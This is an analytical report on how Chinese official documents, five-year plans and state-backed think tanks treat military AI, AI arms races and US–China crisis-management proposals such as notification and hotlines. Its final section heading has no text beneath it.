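# Chinese positions on AI arms races and international cooperation: what official documents say and where they stay silent

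## Who speaks for China on AI, and how to read an official document

The Chinese government's declared policy on military AI is to oppose an AI arms race, keep weapons under human control, and call for international rules made under the United Nations. Military AI means any AI that armed forces use, from logistics and planning to choosing targets. An AI arms race here means that rival states speed up military AI because each fears the other's progress, and all of them spend more or take more risk without becoming safer.

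*China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), published by the government's State Council Information Office, states that China "does not and will not engage in any AI arms race". The same passage describes the modernization of China's own forces and names no weapon or use of AI that the Chinese military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), would give up. Most Chinese documents on the subject have a similar omission. How much the omission means depends on who wrote the text, for which readers, and whether the author could make promises for the PLA.

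### Which documents carry weight

The most authoritative documents are those that the top leadership approves together. Orders from the Communist Party's Central Committee and from the State Council, China's cabinet, carry the authority of the whole leadership, as Ang (2023) explains in *Ambiguity and Clarity in China's Adaptive Policy Communication*, and local governments have to act on them. Both of China's big AI development plans, the 2017 plan and the 2025 "AI+" plan, came from the State Council, according to Sheehan (2026) in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* Five-year plans are also among the documents with the greatest policymaking authority, according to Wang (2025) in *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party*, because party leaders agree on them only after long bargaining. All these plans tell China's own officials what to build,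 so they are good evidence of the leadership's priorities, but their drafters had little reason to reassure foreign militaries.

White papers are meant to inform readers abroad. The State Council Information Office publishes them in the government's name, and when it released the defence white paper of July 2019, the state news agency gave the aim as "helping the international community better understand China's national defense" (Xinhua's *China issues white paper on national defense in new era* (2019)). The army plays a large part in writing the defence papers. A researcher at the PLA's Academy of Military Science helped write the 2019 text, according to Beijing Review's *Serving Peace and Justice* (2019). Other ministries then review the draft. One China specialist, speaking on a panel reported by the American research organization CNA (2013), described an earlier edition as "not just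 the PLA's white paper". According to the Jamestown Foundation's *The 2013 Defense White Paper in Perspective*, the government would not use a white paper to announce a new policy. White papers are therefore a dependable record of agreed policy but a poor place to look for new policy. If the arms control papers go through the same vetting, an omission about the army is unlikely to be an oversight.

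The Foreign Ministry's own papers rank lower. In a 2013 issue of China Strategic Perspectives, Paul Godwin and Alice Miller ranked the statements that Beijing makes in a crisis by authority. Statements in the name of the government rank highest, followed by statements in the name of the Foreign Ministry, statements by the ministry's spokesperson, and remarks at press briefings. Godwin and Miller developed the ranking to study warnings of war, such as those before China's attack on Vietnam in 1979, and it does not include position papers. A position paper probably belongs near the ministry statement, as a considered, official text that ranks a step below one issued in the name of the whole government. The working papers that Chinese diplomats file at UN meetings set out what China will argue for in one negotiation. They can be more precise than anything written for the public because other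 delegations will examine the wording closely.

A readout is a government's own summary of a meeting, and the other side may publish a different one or none. After the first US–China talks on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024, the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania posted China's readout on its WeChat blog (Geopolitechs). If a point appears in only one side's readout, a reader can be sure only that this side wanted it on record.

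Papers by state-backed institutes are not binding. These institutes include the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which sits under the industry ministry, and the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, which has ties to the Ministry of State Security. Mokry (2025) observes in *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda* that Beijing gives such experts more room than officials to spell out what its vague concepts mean. Experts' wording sometimes reaches official documents. Wang traces one case in which a 2013 military textbook set the goal of a "world-class air force", Xi Jinping called in early 2016 for a "world-class military", and the phrase entered the next Party Congress report. The textbook's wording very likely gave rise to Xi's. An essay from the think tank CIRSD describes a similar "policy funnel" for China's civilian AI regulations, in which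 scholars and companies debate ideas before officials write them into rules. Most institute papers never influence policy, however, and an outside reader can't tell at publication which ones will.

### The Foreign Ministry and the Central Military Commission

The Foreign Ministry speaks for China on arms control, including on AI. Sheehan reports that its Department of Arms Control coordinates AI work across the ministry and that the department's head has the title "coordinator for AI affairs". The Central Military Commission, chaired by the party's general secretary, Xi Jinping, commands the PLA and publishes little about AI.

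According to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026), the ministry can frame broad principles in international talks but lacks the rank, budget and technical staff to direct the bodies that run Chinese AI, including the PLA. The military works through its own channel. Since 2018 the Commission has had "rapid response groups" in cities such as Shenzhen, Chongqing and Xi'an that look for commercial breakthroughs and connect them to military users.

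The delegation that China sent to Geneva in 2024 shows the split. Sheehan lists the Foreign Ministry, the science and industry ministries, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the party's foreign affairs commission, but no military body. His list for the American side omits the Pentagon too, but the Pentagon has had a public directive on autonomy in weapons since 2012, while the Central Military Commission has published no equivalent.

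Chinese officials are expected to present one agreed position abroad, so a Foreign Ministry paper on military AI is still fair evidence of that position. It is much weaker evidence that anyone has ordered the military to act on it.

### Why a promise may not change the other side's choice

A promise to stay out of an arms race is useful to other states if it lets them hold back too. The obstacle is the security dilemma, in which one state arms to feel safer, its neighbour feels less safe and arms in turn, and both end up in a race neither wanted.

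In this table, two states, A and B, each choose whether to restrain their military AI or race. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both states do best when both hold back. But a state that holds back alone gets 0, so A's choice depends on the probability *p* it assigns to B holding back. On average, holding back is worth 4*p* to A, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Holding back is therefore better for A only if *p* is above two thirds.

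Suppose A puts *p* at one half, and B promises restraint in a way A cannot check. A sincere B would make this promise, but so would a B that plans to race, because it gets 3 if A believes the promise and holds back, and only 2 if A races. A therefore learns nothing from the promise, and *p* stays at one half. A expects 2 from restraint and 2.5 from racing, so it races. If B reasons the same way, each gets 2 when both could have had 4. Inspections that raised A's confidence to nine tenths would reverse the choice, because A would then expect 3.6 from restraint and 2.9 from racing.

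These payoffs may be too favorable to cooperation. If a lone lead in military AI is worth more than mutual restraint, say 5 instead of the 3, then racing has the higher payoff whatever the other side does, and A would race even if it fully believed the other side's promise not to. Checking compliance would then help only if it exposed a breach early enough for the other side to respond before the lead was worth much. People who disagree about whether arms control for AI is possible often disagree about which of these two games the great powers are in.

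AI makes the checking harder. Satellites can count missile silos, but they can't show whether a drone's software waits for a person's approval, and an update can change whether it does.

Beijing has an answer of sorts, though it gives it for nuclear weapons. In the 2025 white paper, the State Council Information Office argued that states should decide for themselves how transparent to be, and that openness about "intentions and policies" matters most in practice. In terms of the table, A would have to raise *p* on B's word. The best argument for this approach is China's pledge never to use nuclear weapons first, which Beijing has repeated since its first nuclear test in 1964. A promise that a state keeps for decades, even though it limits its options, is stronger evidence of its intentions than a new one. China also accepts inspections in some areas, and by the end of 2024 it had received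 701 on-site inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

### Where governments discuss military AI

The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), to which China is a party, restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Since 2017, a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has met under it in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets without further human action. The CCW decides by consensus, so one state can block a decision, and a government that would rather have no treaty can let another state object.

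The First Committee of the UN General Assembly handles disarmament. Every UN member has a seat, and the committee decides by majority. Its resolutions are not legally binding, but they leave a record of how states voted, which the CCW rarely produces because it works by consensus. China also submits its own drafts there, including a 2021 resolution against what it regards as undue limits on developing countries' access to technology.

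The Netherlands and South Korea started REAIM, a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, outside the UN. Its summits in 2023, 2024 and 2026 each produced a non-binding declaration that governments could choose to join.

### Five questions for every document

The cases that follow differ in length, author and audience. Putting the same questions to each makes them comparable.

1. Does the government name an arms race, and does it say who causes it? Blame is a claim about someone else's conduct, and it can take up the space where a statement about one's own would go.
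2. Does it include China's own forces? An appeal to "all countries" covers the PLA by implication only.
3. Does it make a commitment, that is, a statement of what China itself will or will not do, specific enough for others to tell whether China has kept it? "We will not use nuclear weapons first" passes. "A prudent and responsible approach" does not.
4. Does it define its key terms? "Human control" could mean that a person approves each strike, or that a person switched the weapon on an hour ago.
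5. Does it provide for checking, transparency or a date?

It is more useful to ask where a phrase came from, which leaders took it up, and whether it reached the most authoritative documents than to count how often it appears. Wang criticizes analysts who concluded that security had overtaken other policies because the word "security" appeared 91 times in the 2022 Party Congress report, up from 54 in the previous one.

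A document is silent when it leaves out something that belongs to its own stated subject, or that comparable documents cover. The party-state keeps classified, internal and open records. Foreigners see the open ones, in which leaders present decisions they have already made. Those decisions have become harder to follow, and even party members now find it hard to understand which ones the leadership makes and why, according to the Government of Canada's *Reading China from afar*. A limit on AI weapons could therefore exist in an internal PLA regulation that no outsider has read. Silence does show that Beijing has not told other states of such a limit, so they can neither rely on it nor complain of a breach.

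The Chinese state can write a hard limit when it wants one, so a missing limit needs a better explanation than official style. In 2011, for example, the State Council capped the country's water use at 670 billion cubic metres a year. Ang sorted 4,923 central directives from 1978 to 2017 by their wording and found that 34 percent stated clearly what officials should or should not do, while 23 percent were ambiguous. Most of the rest were routine notices. Ambiguity was most common in directives on new industries, which include AI. Excluding routine notices, 59 percent of those were ambiguous. These directives were orders to Chinese officials, though, and diplomats have other reasons to be vague.

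The Chinese and English versions of an official document can also differ, sometimes in ways that are easy to miss. In testimony published as FPRI's *Hearing on China's Narratives Regarding National Security Policy* (2011), the witness advised asking what the authorities hope to achieve whenever they say one thing at home and another abroad. Mokry points out that the 2025 white paper blames the world's arms races on 个别国家, which can mean one country or a few, while the official English always uses "a certain country" and so can only mean the United States. She also quotes the Chinese text as requiring AI systems to stay under human control "at all times" (始终). The official English asks that "all relevant weapons systems are under human control", without "at all times".

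## The 2017 national AI plan and the five-year plans that followed

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, told officials to make the country the world leader in AI by 2030. Its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), available in full English translation from Stanford's DigiChina project, is still the starting point for Chinese AI policy. In the plan, the council also orders officials to move civilian AI quickly into national defence and to deepen international cooperation on AI rules. The phrase "arms race" does not appear in it, and none of its passages on cooperation mentions military use.

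### Level by 2020, ahead by 2030

The plan has three deadlines.

| | By 2020 | By 2025 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Standing** | In step with the most advanced countries | Some technologies and uses lead the world | The world's "primary AI innovation center" |
| **Core AI industry** | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
| **Related industries** | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |
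| **Rules** | First ethical norms and regulations, in some areas | First AI laws, and the means to assess AI's safety | A fuller body of laws and norms |
| **Defence** | No target | One of several fields in which AI is in wide use | AI "greatly expanded" into defence and other fields |

Defence first appears in the 2017 plan's targets for 2025, without a number. Most of the plan is about civilian life, including farms, courts, hospitals and care for the elderly. The military task is the shortest of the plan's six main tasks, at a single paragraph.

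At the start of the 2017 plan, the State Council argued that China had to move quickly on AI, which it called "a new focus of international competition". It said the major developed countries had already made AI a national strategy for both their economies and their security, while China faced a more complex international situation and still lagged in basic theory, core algorithms, high-end chips and skilled people. It concluded that China had to "firmly seize the strategic initiative" and build a "first-mover advantage".

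This is close to the reasoning of the security dilemma, but the plan does not discuss how other countries might respond once China sped up. Its list of AI's dangers covers jobs, privacy, the law and "challenges in international relations and norms", but it does not explain the last. The idea of an AI arms race was already circulating in China, and a state-backed institute was writing about it by 2018.

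The gap may be innocent, since most of the competition in the plan is economic, and an economic race can leave everyone richer. But the plan cites both national security and competitiveness as reasons to hurry, and it gives the armed forces a share of the results.

### From the laboratory to the army

Military-civil fusion is the Chinese policy of sharing technology, firms and research between the civilian economy and the armed forces. Translators translate the Chinese term, *junmin ronghe*, as "fusion" or "integration", and the DigiChina translation uses "integration". In January 2017, six months before the AI plan, the party set up a central commission under Xi Jinping to direct the policy.

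The State Council ordered regular channels of communication on AI between universities, research institutes, companies and the arms industry. Civilian researchers would join major defence projects, and both sides would share technical standards and research platforms. If a university laboratory wrote software to coordinate a swarm of delivery drones, for example, an arms manufacturer would hear of it through these channels. Common standards would make the software easier to fit to military hardware, and the laboratory's staff could help to adapt it. Defence technology would also be passed to civilian industry.

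The plan names three military uses: "command and decision-making, military deduction, defense equipment". ("Military deduction" is probably a literal translation of the Chinese term for war-gaming.) It also says that AI of all kinds should be "quickly embedded in the field of national defense innovation".

The plan attaches no condition to the use of AI to support command decisions, although this use bears directly on human control. It uses the phrase "human in the loop" for a research topic, the design of systems that combine human and machine intelligence. In arms control, the phrase usually means that a person must approve an attack.

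### Cooperation without the military

The plan's passages on foreign cooperation are mostly about business and science. The State Council promised help for Chinese companies that buy or invest in AI firms abroad, encouraged foreign companies to open research centres in China, and called for joint research centres under the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of overseas investment. Chinese institutions were to recruit leading foreign scientists in fields such as machine learning and robotics.

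The plan devotes one sentence to global governance, in which China would "actively participate in global governance of AI", work with others on laws and international rules, and study shared problems such as "robot alienation and safety supervision". "Robot alienation" seems to mean robots turning against the purposes people built them for. The plan does not mention the related issue of autonomous weapons, which governments had been discussing in Geneva since 2014.

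The two orders appear together in one of the plan's four basic principles, "Open-Source and Open". It covers sharing between companies and universities, "two-way conversion" between military and civilian research, and participation in AI research and management worldwide. Openness here means that knowledge, people and money should go wherever Chinese innovation needs them. On that understanding, foreign partners and military engineers contribute to the same national effort, so the two orders do not conflict. A government that believed it was behind also had a reason to want both, since foreign partners would help it catch up and faster military adoption would protect it in the meantime.

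A foreign university that works with a Chinese one may be contributing to research that the plan opens to the arms industry. The plan does not tell anyone to pass foreign research to the PLA, and it is not evidence that any particular partnership did so. But it also contains no safeguard that a foreign partner could rely on, such as a rule that the results of joint projects stay in civilian use.

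### From "intelligent warfare" to "intelligent combat forces"

Chinese military writers describe three stages in the PLA's modernization. Mechanization gave it engines and armour, informatization gave it computers and networks, and intelligentization is now meant to build AI into its forces. The 2017 AI plan mostly uses "intelligentization" to refer to the economy and society. Three months after the plan's release, Xi told the 19th Party Congress that China would speed up the intelligentization of its military.

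The defence white paper of July 2019 explained the reasoning to foreign readers: armed forces around the world were adopting AI, and "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". It warned that the PLA still lagged far behind the leading militaries and risked technological surprise. The paper promises that China does not engage in a nuclear arms race with any country, but it makes no equivalent promise about AI.

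The 14th Five-Year Plan turned the forecast into an instruction in 2021. It calls for faster "development of intelligentized weapons and equipment", in the translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. It sets a modernization goal for 2027, the centenary of the PLA, and lists AI among the fields that military and civilian planners should develop together. Its section on international digital cooperation names the UN as the main channel for making rules. It lists data security, digital currency and digital taxes as topics for those rules, but not AI.

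The next major AI policy dropped the 2017 plan's task of bringing AI into defence. In its *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), usually called "AI Plus", the State Council ordered the adoption of AI in science, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and global cooperation. It set a target of more than 70 percent adoption for smart devices and AI agents by 2027, and more than 90 percent by 2030. The United States Studies Centre's *Intelligent everything* places the policy in a direct line from the 2017 plan, but all that remains of the defence task is a clause, in a paragraph on public safety, about using AI for "maintaining and shaping national security". The language on cooperation is much warmer than in 2017, with AI described as an "international public good" and the UN as the "primary channel" for governing it.

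Both threads are in the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. The legislature adopted it in March 2026, based on a proposal the CCP Central Committee (2025) had approved the previous October. EUCLERA, a project on Chinese legal reform, translated the plan into English as *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*. In the chapter on the armed forces, the leadership promises to "fast-track the development of unmanned, intelligent combat forces and counter-capabilities". The defence publisher Janes also interprets the plan as prioritising the PLA's move towards "intelligentised" warfare.

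Since 2021, the order has expanded from weapons and equipment to whole forces and the means of defeating an enemy's forces. New types of forces are also to be developed at scale and made ready for combat. Determining whether the PLA has carried out these instructions would require evidence from procurement records and fielded systems.

The plans for cooperation have become more concrete over the same years. In 2017 the State Council wrote only of promoting "international AI organizations". The 2026 plan includes a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, an AI platform for Belt and Road countries and an international centre for AI applications. Member countries would draw up regulations, technical standards and ethical guidelines together, and China would help developing countries build their own AI capacity. In a later chapter, China promises to propose international rules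 on AI, but these are placed under economic governance. The chapter also lists fields for international security cooperation, from food and energy to data, biology and counter-terrorism, but the list does not include military AI.

The 2017 AI plan covered both aims. By 2026, the five-year plan's AI chapters covered industry and cooperation, while the military had separate chapters more than a hundred pages later. This may be an ordinary division of labour, since the State Council does not command the PLA. But a foreign official who reads only China's AI policy will get the impression that the programme is civilian.

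China's view of its own position changed too. *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (MIT FutureTech, 2026) reports that many researchers noticed a confident tone in the 2026 plan. One of them, Meicen Sun, recalled that five years earlier Chinese science policymakers were worried about falling too far behind the United States. If lagging had been the only reason to hurry, catching up should have eased the pressure, but the orders to the military became more urgent. The plan's drafters would answer that the threat had grown as well. They describe rivalry between major countries as "more intricate and intense than ever", and American controls on the sale of advanced chips, in force since 2022, gave them some grounds for that view.

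### Where military-civil fusion went

The 2017 plan has a section named for military-civil fusion. The chapters on the same subject in the 14th and 15th Five-Year Plans do not use that name. Both plans instead use a phrase that CSET translates as an "integrated national strategic system and capability". "AI Plus" does not mention the policy.

The 2021 plan still calls for civilian and military research results to move in both directions and for the two sides to share scientific facilities. The 2026 plan adds an instruction to "improve the channel for military adoption" of frontier technology from civilian sources. It also calls for compatible military and civilian standards, and for major infrastructure that meets defence requirements.

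The replacement phrase was not new either. Xi used it alongside military-civil fusion in his report to the 2017 Party Congress, as part of the same programme. Its later use could therefore reflect progress from the method to the goal. More likely, China dropped the older name because the United States had made it a ground for restrictions. In May 2020, President Trump barred graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support the "military-civil fusion strategy". Chinese universities looking for foreign partners therefore had good reason to avoid the label. Under either explanation, the disappearance of the name is poor evidence that the policy has ended.

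### Do development plans belong in this comparison?

A Chinese official could fairly object that readers shouldn't expect arms control proposals in a development plan. China could make those elsewhere, including at the talks in Geneva.

The United States also combines the two aims. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, opens by saying the country is in a "race to achieve global dominance" in AI. It calls for the Pentagon to adopt AI faster and has a chapter on international AI diplomacy. The Chinese plans have similar ambitions. The 2017 plan aims for world leadership, and the 15th Five-Year Plan aims for "a dominant position of technological development", in EUCLERA's translation.

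The objection is a good answer to the claim that the plans prove bad faith. A government can want both a stronger army and common rules, and most governments do. During the Cold War, both superpowers built nuclear missiles while negotiating limits on them.

It is less successful at explaining what the plans leave out. In the 2017 plan, the State Council not only listed things to build but also ordered work on accountability, ethics and safety, singled out self-driving vehicles and service robots for early legislation, and promised to punish the misuse of data. The plan therefore covers both restraint and defence, but not restraint in the military use of AI.

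A domestic AI policy can include such limits. In October 2024 the Biden administration issued a framework for AI in American national security that required agencies to adopt the technology faster and also prohibited some uses. One prohibition was on removing human control from the actions that inform and carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. A later president can withdraw such a rule, and outsiders cannot easily check compliance, but other governments can at least learn from it what American officials may not do.

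### The five questions

| | 2017 AI plan | 15th Five-Year Plan |
|---|---|---|
| **Does it name an arms race, and who causes it?** | No. Developed countries are competing to lead in AI. | Not in its AI and military chapters. "Hegemony and power politics" are a growing threat, but no country is named as their source. |
| **Does it include China's own forces?** | Yes, as users of AI | Yes, in two chapters on building up the armed forces |
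| **Does it make a commitment to restraint?** | No | No |
| **Does it define its key terms?** | No. AI should be "safe, reliable, and controllable", with no account of who controls it or how. | No. "Intelligent combat forces" could mean anything from better logistics software to autonomous weapons. |
| **Does it provide for checking, transparency or a date?** | Dates and yearly reviews for development, none for restraint | Dates and reviews for development, none for restraint |

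The last row shows that checking progress is routine inside the Chinese system. An office in the science ministry was to oversee the 2017 plan, with annual and mid-term assessments. For the 15th Five-Year Plan, mid-term and final evaluations go to the party's Central Committee, and every region and department has to report on its part. If the leadership set a limit on military AI, it would have a way to check whether its own officials were complying, but foreign governments would still need a way to see the results.

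## What state-backed research institutes say about an AI arms race

In the 2017 plan, the State Council told officials to win an international competition in AI but did not address whether that competition could become an arms race. Fourteen months later, an institute under the industry ministry raised that possibility in a single clause. Chinese researchers have since written about it at length. Some propose measures, such as advance notice of AI deployments, that would require far more of the PLA than the government's policy papers do.

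### A clause in a paper on AI security

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) published its *Artificial Intelligence Security White Paper* in September 2018. Although it is called a white paper, it is an institute's publication and not a government statement. The excerpts in DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) cover its opening framework and its recommendations, which mostly concern civilian matters such as data leaks, flawed algorithms, unemployment, policing and online censorship.

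In its recommendations on law and ethics, CAICT called for ethical norms for researchers and developers. These norms should keep AI consistent with human values, "avoid an AI arms race between countries", and create prosperity that the whole of society shares. CAICT did not say which countries might race or how they could avoid it.

The list closely resembles the Asilomar Principles, 23 guidelines from a 2017 conference of AI researchers in California. Both include AI that fits human values and shared prosperity, and one of the Asilomar Principles is to avoid an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons. CAICT mentions the principles in its introduction, so it probably took the arms race clause from them and left out the reference to weapons.

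The translated excerpts mention military AI once, in a definition of national security risks that includes dangers from AI "in military operations, public opinion, and other fields". The definition treats military AI as a possible threat to China and does not cover what the PLA should build or give up.

CAICT suggested in its section on international exchanges that the governments of the major countries set up a dialogue on AI and agree on common ethical standards. China and the United States held their first official talks on AI almost six years later. But CAICT also urged China to "firmly grasp the strategic initiative" in international competition, in nearly the same words as the 2017 plan.

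### Gregory Allen's reading in 2019

Gregory Allen, an American analyst, gave the clause more weight in *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019), published by the Washington think tank CNAS. He had visited China four times in the second half of 2018 and met diplomats, military researchers and company executives. He wrote that CAICT "calls upon the Chinese government" to avoid AI arms races. This overstates the clause, which in DigiChina's translation is one aim in a list about ethics that CAICT does not address to the government in particular.

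One official told Allen that AI could "lower the threshold of military action", because a state that sends machines risks fewer of its own people. In a private conversation with Allen, a senior scholar at a PLA think tank supported "mechanisms that are similar to arms control" for military robots and for AI in cybersecurity, but expected such mechanisms to be unusually difficult because AI is cheap, spreads easily and is hard to monitor.

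Allen heard military men speak about AI with much more enthusiasm in public. At the Xiangshan Forum, a security conference in Beijing, Major General Ding Xiangrong of the Central Military Commission's General Office presented intelligent technology as a way to narrow the gap with the leading militaries. Zeng Yi, an executive at one of China's largest arms companies, told the forum that "there will be no people fighting" on future battlefields. He predicted that lethal autonomous weapons would be commonplace by 2025.

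Allen concluded that most Chinese leaders thought military AI was inevitable and were pursuing it aggressively. He did not think this proved them insincere, because states have often lamented arms races while taking part in them. He was more suspicious of a paper China filed at the UN in April 2018, which defined autonomous weapons so narrowly that a ban using its definition would have stopped almost nothing.

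His report predates the Foreign Ministry's 2021 position paper on military AI and the 2025 white paper on arms control. At the time, a foreigner had to learn much of this from private remarks. Chinese officials have since made their concern about an arms race public, but their private support for something like arms control is harder to find in what they publish.

### Seven years of talks with Brookings

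The fullest record of Chinese experts' proposals comes from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), founded in November 2018. Tsinghua is a state university, and the centre has close ties to the government. Fu Ying, who chaired it in 2020, is a former vice foreign minister. CISS states in its *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that several ministries, including the Foreign Ministry, commission research from it.

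Since October 2019, CISS and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, have run a Track II dialogue, in which scholars and former officials meet without speaking for their governments. They had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026).

Fu and John Allen, a retired Marine general who was then president of Brookings, described the first three rounds in *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (2020). The two teams discussed whether some targets should be off limits to AI weapons and whether some regions should be free of them. They also discussed whether states should promise not to corrupt each other's training data, since an attacker could teach a system to mistake civilian targets for military ones. Both teams agreed that AI weapons should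 comply with international law and operate under "appropriate human oversight or control". Fu and Allen did not name any target the teams had agreed to rule out.

Fu did not think a total ban on AI weapons was realistic. She called military use of AI "all but inevitable" and expected long negotiations over a ban. The Chinese team suggested grading weapons by their autonomy instead, perhaps in five levels from "semi-automated" to "fully automated".

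A scale like this would let negotiators set different rules for different machines. For example, a drone that only steers itself might need little supervision, while a gun that picks its own targets might need an operator who can stop it. Before using the scale, governments would have to agree on where one level ends and the next begins, which Fu did not specify. China's official definition of an unacceptable autonomous weapon uses a list of features instead of a scale.

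Fu also wrote that countries should prohibit decision-support systems that are "not cognizant of responsibility or risk". Taken literally, this would ban all AI advice to commanders, because no one has shown that a machine can be aware of responsibility. It would also conflict with the 2017 plan, which ordered the use of AI in military "command and decision-making". Fu probably meant something narrower, but even a narrower ban would set a limit that the plan does not.

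The teams also lacked shared definitions, which made it hard for each side to understand the other precisely, according to the transcript of a Brookings event (2025). At their ninth meeting, in Munich in February 2024, they discussed six terms, including "autonomous weapons systems" and "human-machine interaction". They compared the definitions their governments had already published rather than trying to agree on common ones, as Brookings explained that spring. The resulting glossary came out in August 2024.

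Shared definitions are useful because without them, two governments could agree to ban "autonomous weapons" but mean different things. One might mean machines that nobody can switch off, and the other might mean machines that choose their own targets. Dong Ting, a fellow at CISS, told the state newspaper China Daily that the work on definitions was also about "understanding why we define things differently".

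### Who the authors blame

In the 2025 white paper, the government blamed the world's arms races on "a certain country". The institutes' authors disagree with one another about who is responsible for the AI race.

Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, describes the AI arms race as a security dilemma. Her account appears in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a joint American and Chinese article led by Sisson and published by Brookings. In theory, a security dilemma is nobody's fault, but Xiao's examples are mostly American: the White House's talk of "winning the AI race", export controls, and alliances that exclude China. She mentions China's military rise in passing, as something Americans reacted to, and does not discuss the PLA's use of AI.

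Xiao does not expect the rivalry to end. In *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* (2026), she wrote that the two countries may find it difficult to become partners in AI but share a responsibility not to create systemic risks together.

Qi Haotian, a security scholar at Peking University, blames both the Chinese and American governments. In his chapter of the 2026 CISS report, he notes that China has repeatedly said it does not seek an AI arms race, and that senior American officers have signalled restraint too. But he argues that neither side is willing to "appear weak", that each treats the other's new deployments as pressure to catch up, and that they could "win the race but lose security".

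Qi argues that this is worse than an ordinary security dilemma because both countries hope AI will shift the military balance in their favour, not merely preserve what they have. In the payoff table in the first section, this is the harder game, in which a state would race even if it trusted its rival. This is a frank claim for a Chinese scholar to publish about his own country, and it is hard to reconcile with the official position that China's military AI is a response to others.

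He is less frank when he compares the two countries' rules. For the United States, he cites the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, which requires senior officials to review certain weapons before development and again before fielding. He calls China's approach "somewhat more explicitly regulatory", but his examples are appeals to all countries, made in diplomatic initiatives and a position paper, rather than orders to the PLA.

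Fudan University in Shanghai, also a state university, has a centre for AI governance that published two papers around the Beijing summit of May 2026. One of them, *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), blames a "binary logic" in Washington of staying dominant and stopping China from catching up. The paper is about chips and commercial models, and it uses "arms race" to mean an expensive contest over technology in which weapons play little part.

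US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that a US–China protocol should keep powerful models away from "non-state actors". The same Fudan paper notes that this moved the conversation from military competition to a threat both governments could accept as common, and endorses it as a basis for talks. But the shift benefits Beijing as much as Washington, since neither has to discuss what its own military is building.

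### Notice, hotlines and red lines

The joint Brookings article allows a direct comparison of Chinese and American proposals. Sun Chenghao, a fellow at CISS, and Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's former head of policy, both responded to Sisson's analysis of how a military AI failure could grow into a crisis.

| | Sun Chenghao | Colin Kahl |
|---|---|---|
| **Advance notice** | Of deployments | Of peacetime exercises that use AI, such as drone swarms |
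| **Reports afterwards** | After operations | After exercises, on safety lessons |
| **Human control** | Strict in nuclear command and in identifying targets for lethal attacks | A person must authorize any use of weapons in peacetime encounters between the two militaries |
| **Off-limits uses** | To be agreed; he names no category | Using AI to interfere with the other side's nuclear command and communications |
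| **In a crisis** | Joint simulations beforehand; technical checks to tell a malfunction from an attack | Standard procedures for reporting unintended effects; safeguards against faked messages |

Sun's request for advance notice is more demanding than Kahl's proposal. A navy can announce an exercise without revealing much about its war plans, but it would lose surprise if it had to announce that it was sending AI-guided boats into the Taiwan Strait. Kahl is more exact about what each side would promise, so an observer could more easily tell whether either had broken its promises.

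Sun warns that in many weapons officially under human control, the person's role amounts to "formal approval or symbolic oversight". An operator with four seconds to approve a target chosen by a computer would be an example. Sun wants human control to be "demonstrable", which the official phrase "under human control" does not require. He would accept systems without constant human control for some surveillance and logistics, provided that people could check afterwards what the systems had done.

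Sun and Xiao both call for "red lines" in the same article, but Sun means military uses of AI that everyone should forbid, while Xiao means subjects too sensitive for the two countries to cooperate on. A glossary could help clear up such differences.

In the CISS report of June 2026, Sun is more cautious. He advises the governments to build on their existing agreement that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons, rather than "rushing into substantive military dialogues". He would invite Britain, France and Russia to adopt the same principle and then extend it to other "strategic systems with high deterrence potential". He leaves the choice of those systems to Track II talks. He regards a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications as unrealistic.

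Qi's main proposal is a communication channel for establishing whether a dangerous AI malfunction is "real, local, degraded, spoofed, or spreading". Its scope is deliberately limited, and it would not be used to resolve a crisis or settle who was to blame. If an unmanned Chinese boat suddenly turned towards an American destroyer, Beijing would send a short message in a format agreed beforehand. The message would give the time of the incident, what was affected, how sure Beijing was of the cause, any sign that someone had faked the signals, and what Beijing was doing to contain the problem.

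A government planning an attack could lie by sending the same message, so the channel would not build trust by itself. It would help in a real accident, when both sides want to avoid a war and need a reason to wait. It also suits the harder game that Qi describes, because neither country has to stop competing to use it.

Dong Ting makes a similar argument about faked videos. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, one message from Khrushchev took almost twelve hours to reach Kennedy and be decoded, and the two governments set up a hotline the following year. She proposes adding a procedure to existing crisis channels that would give officials a few hours to check a suspicious video before responding publicly.

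CISS and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organization in Geneva, also held four meetings with European experts in 2024 and 2025. In one exercise, the participants considered what would happen if an AI system misidentified a civilian ship. Their summary recommends slowing down AI-assisted decisions at critical moments so that people have time to judge. This recommendation is unusual because armed forces adopt AI largely for its speed.

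### What the PLA's own researchers emphasize

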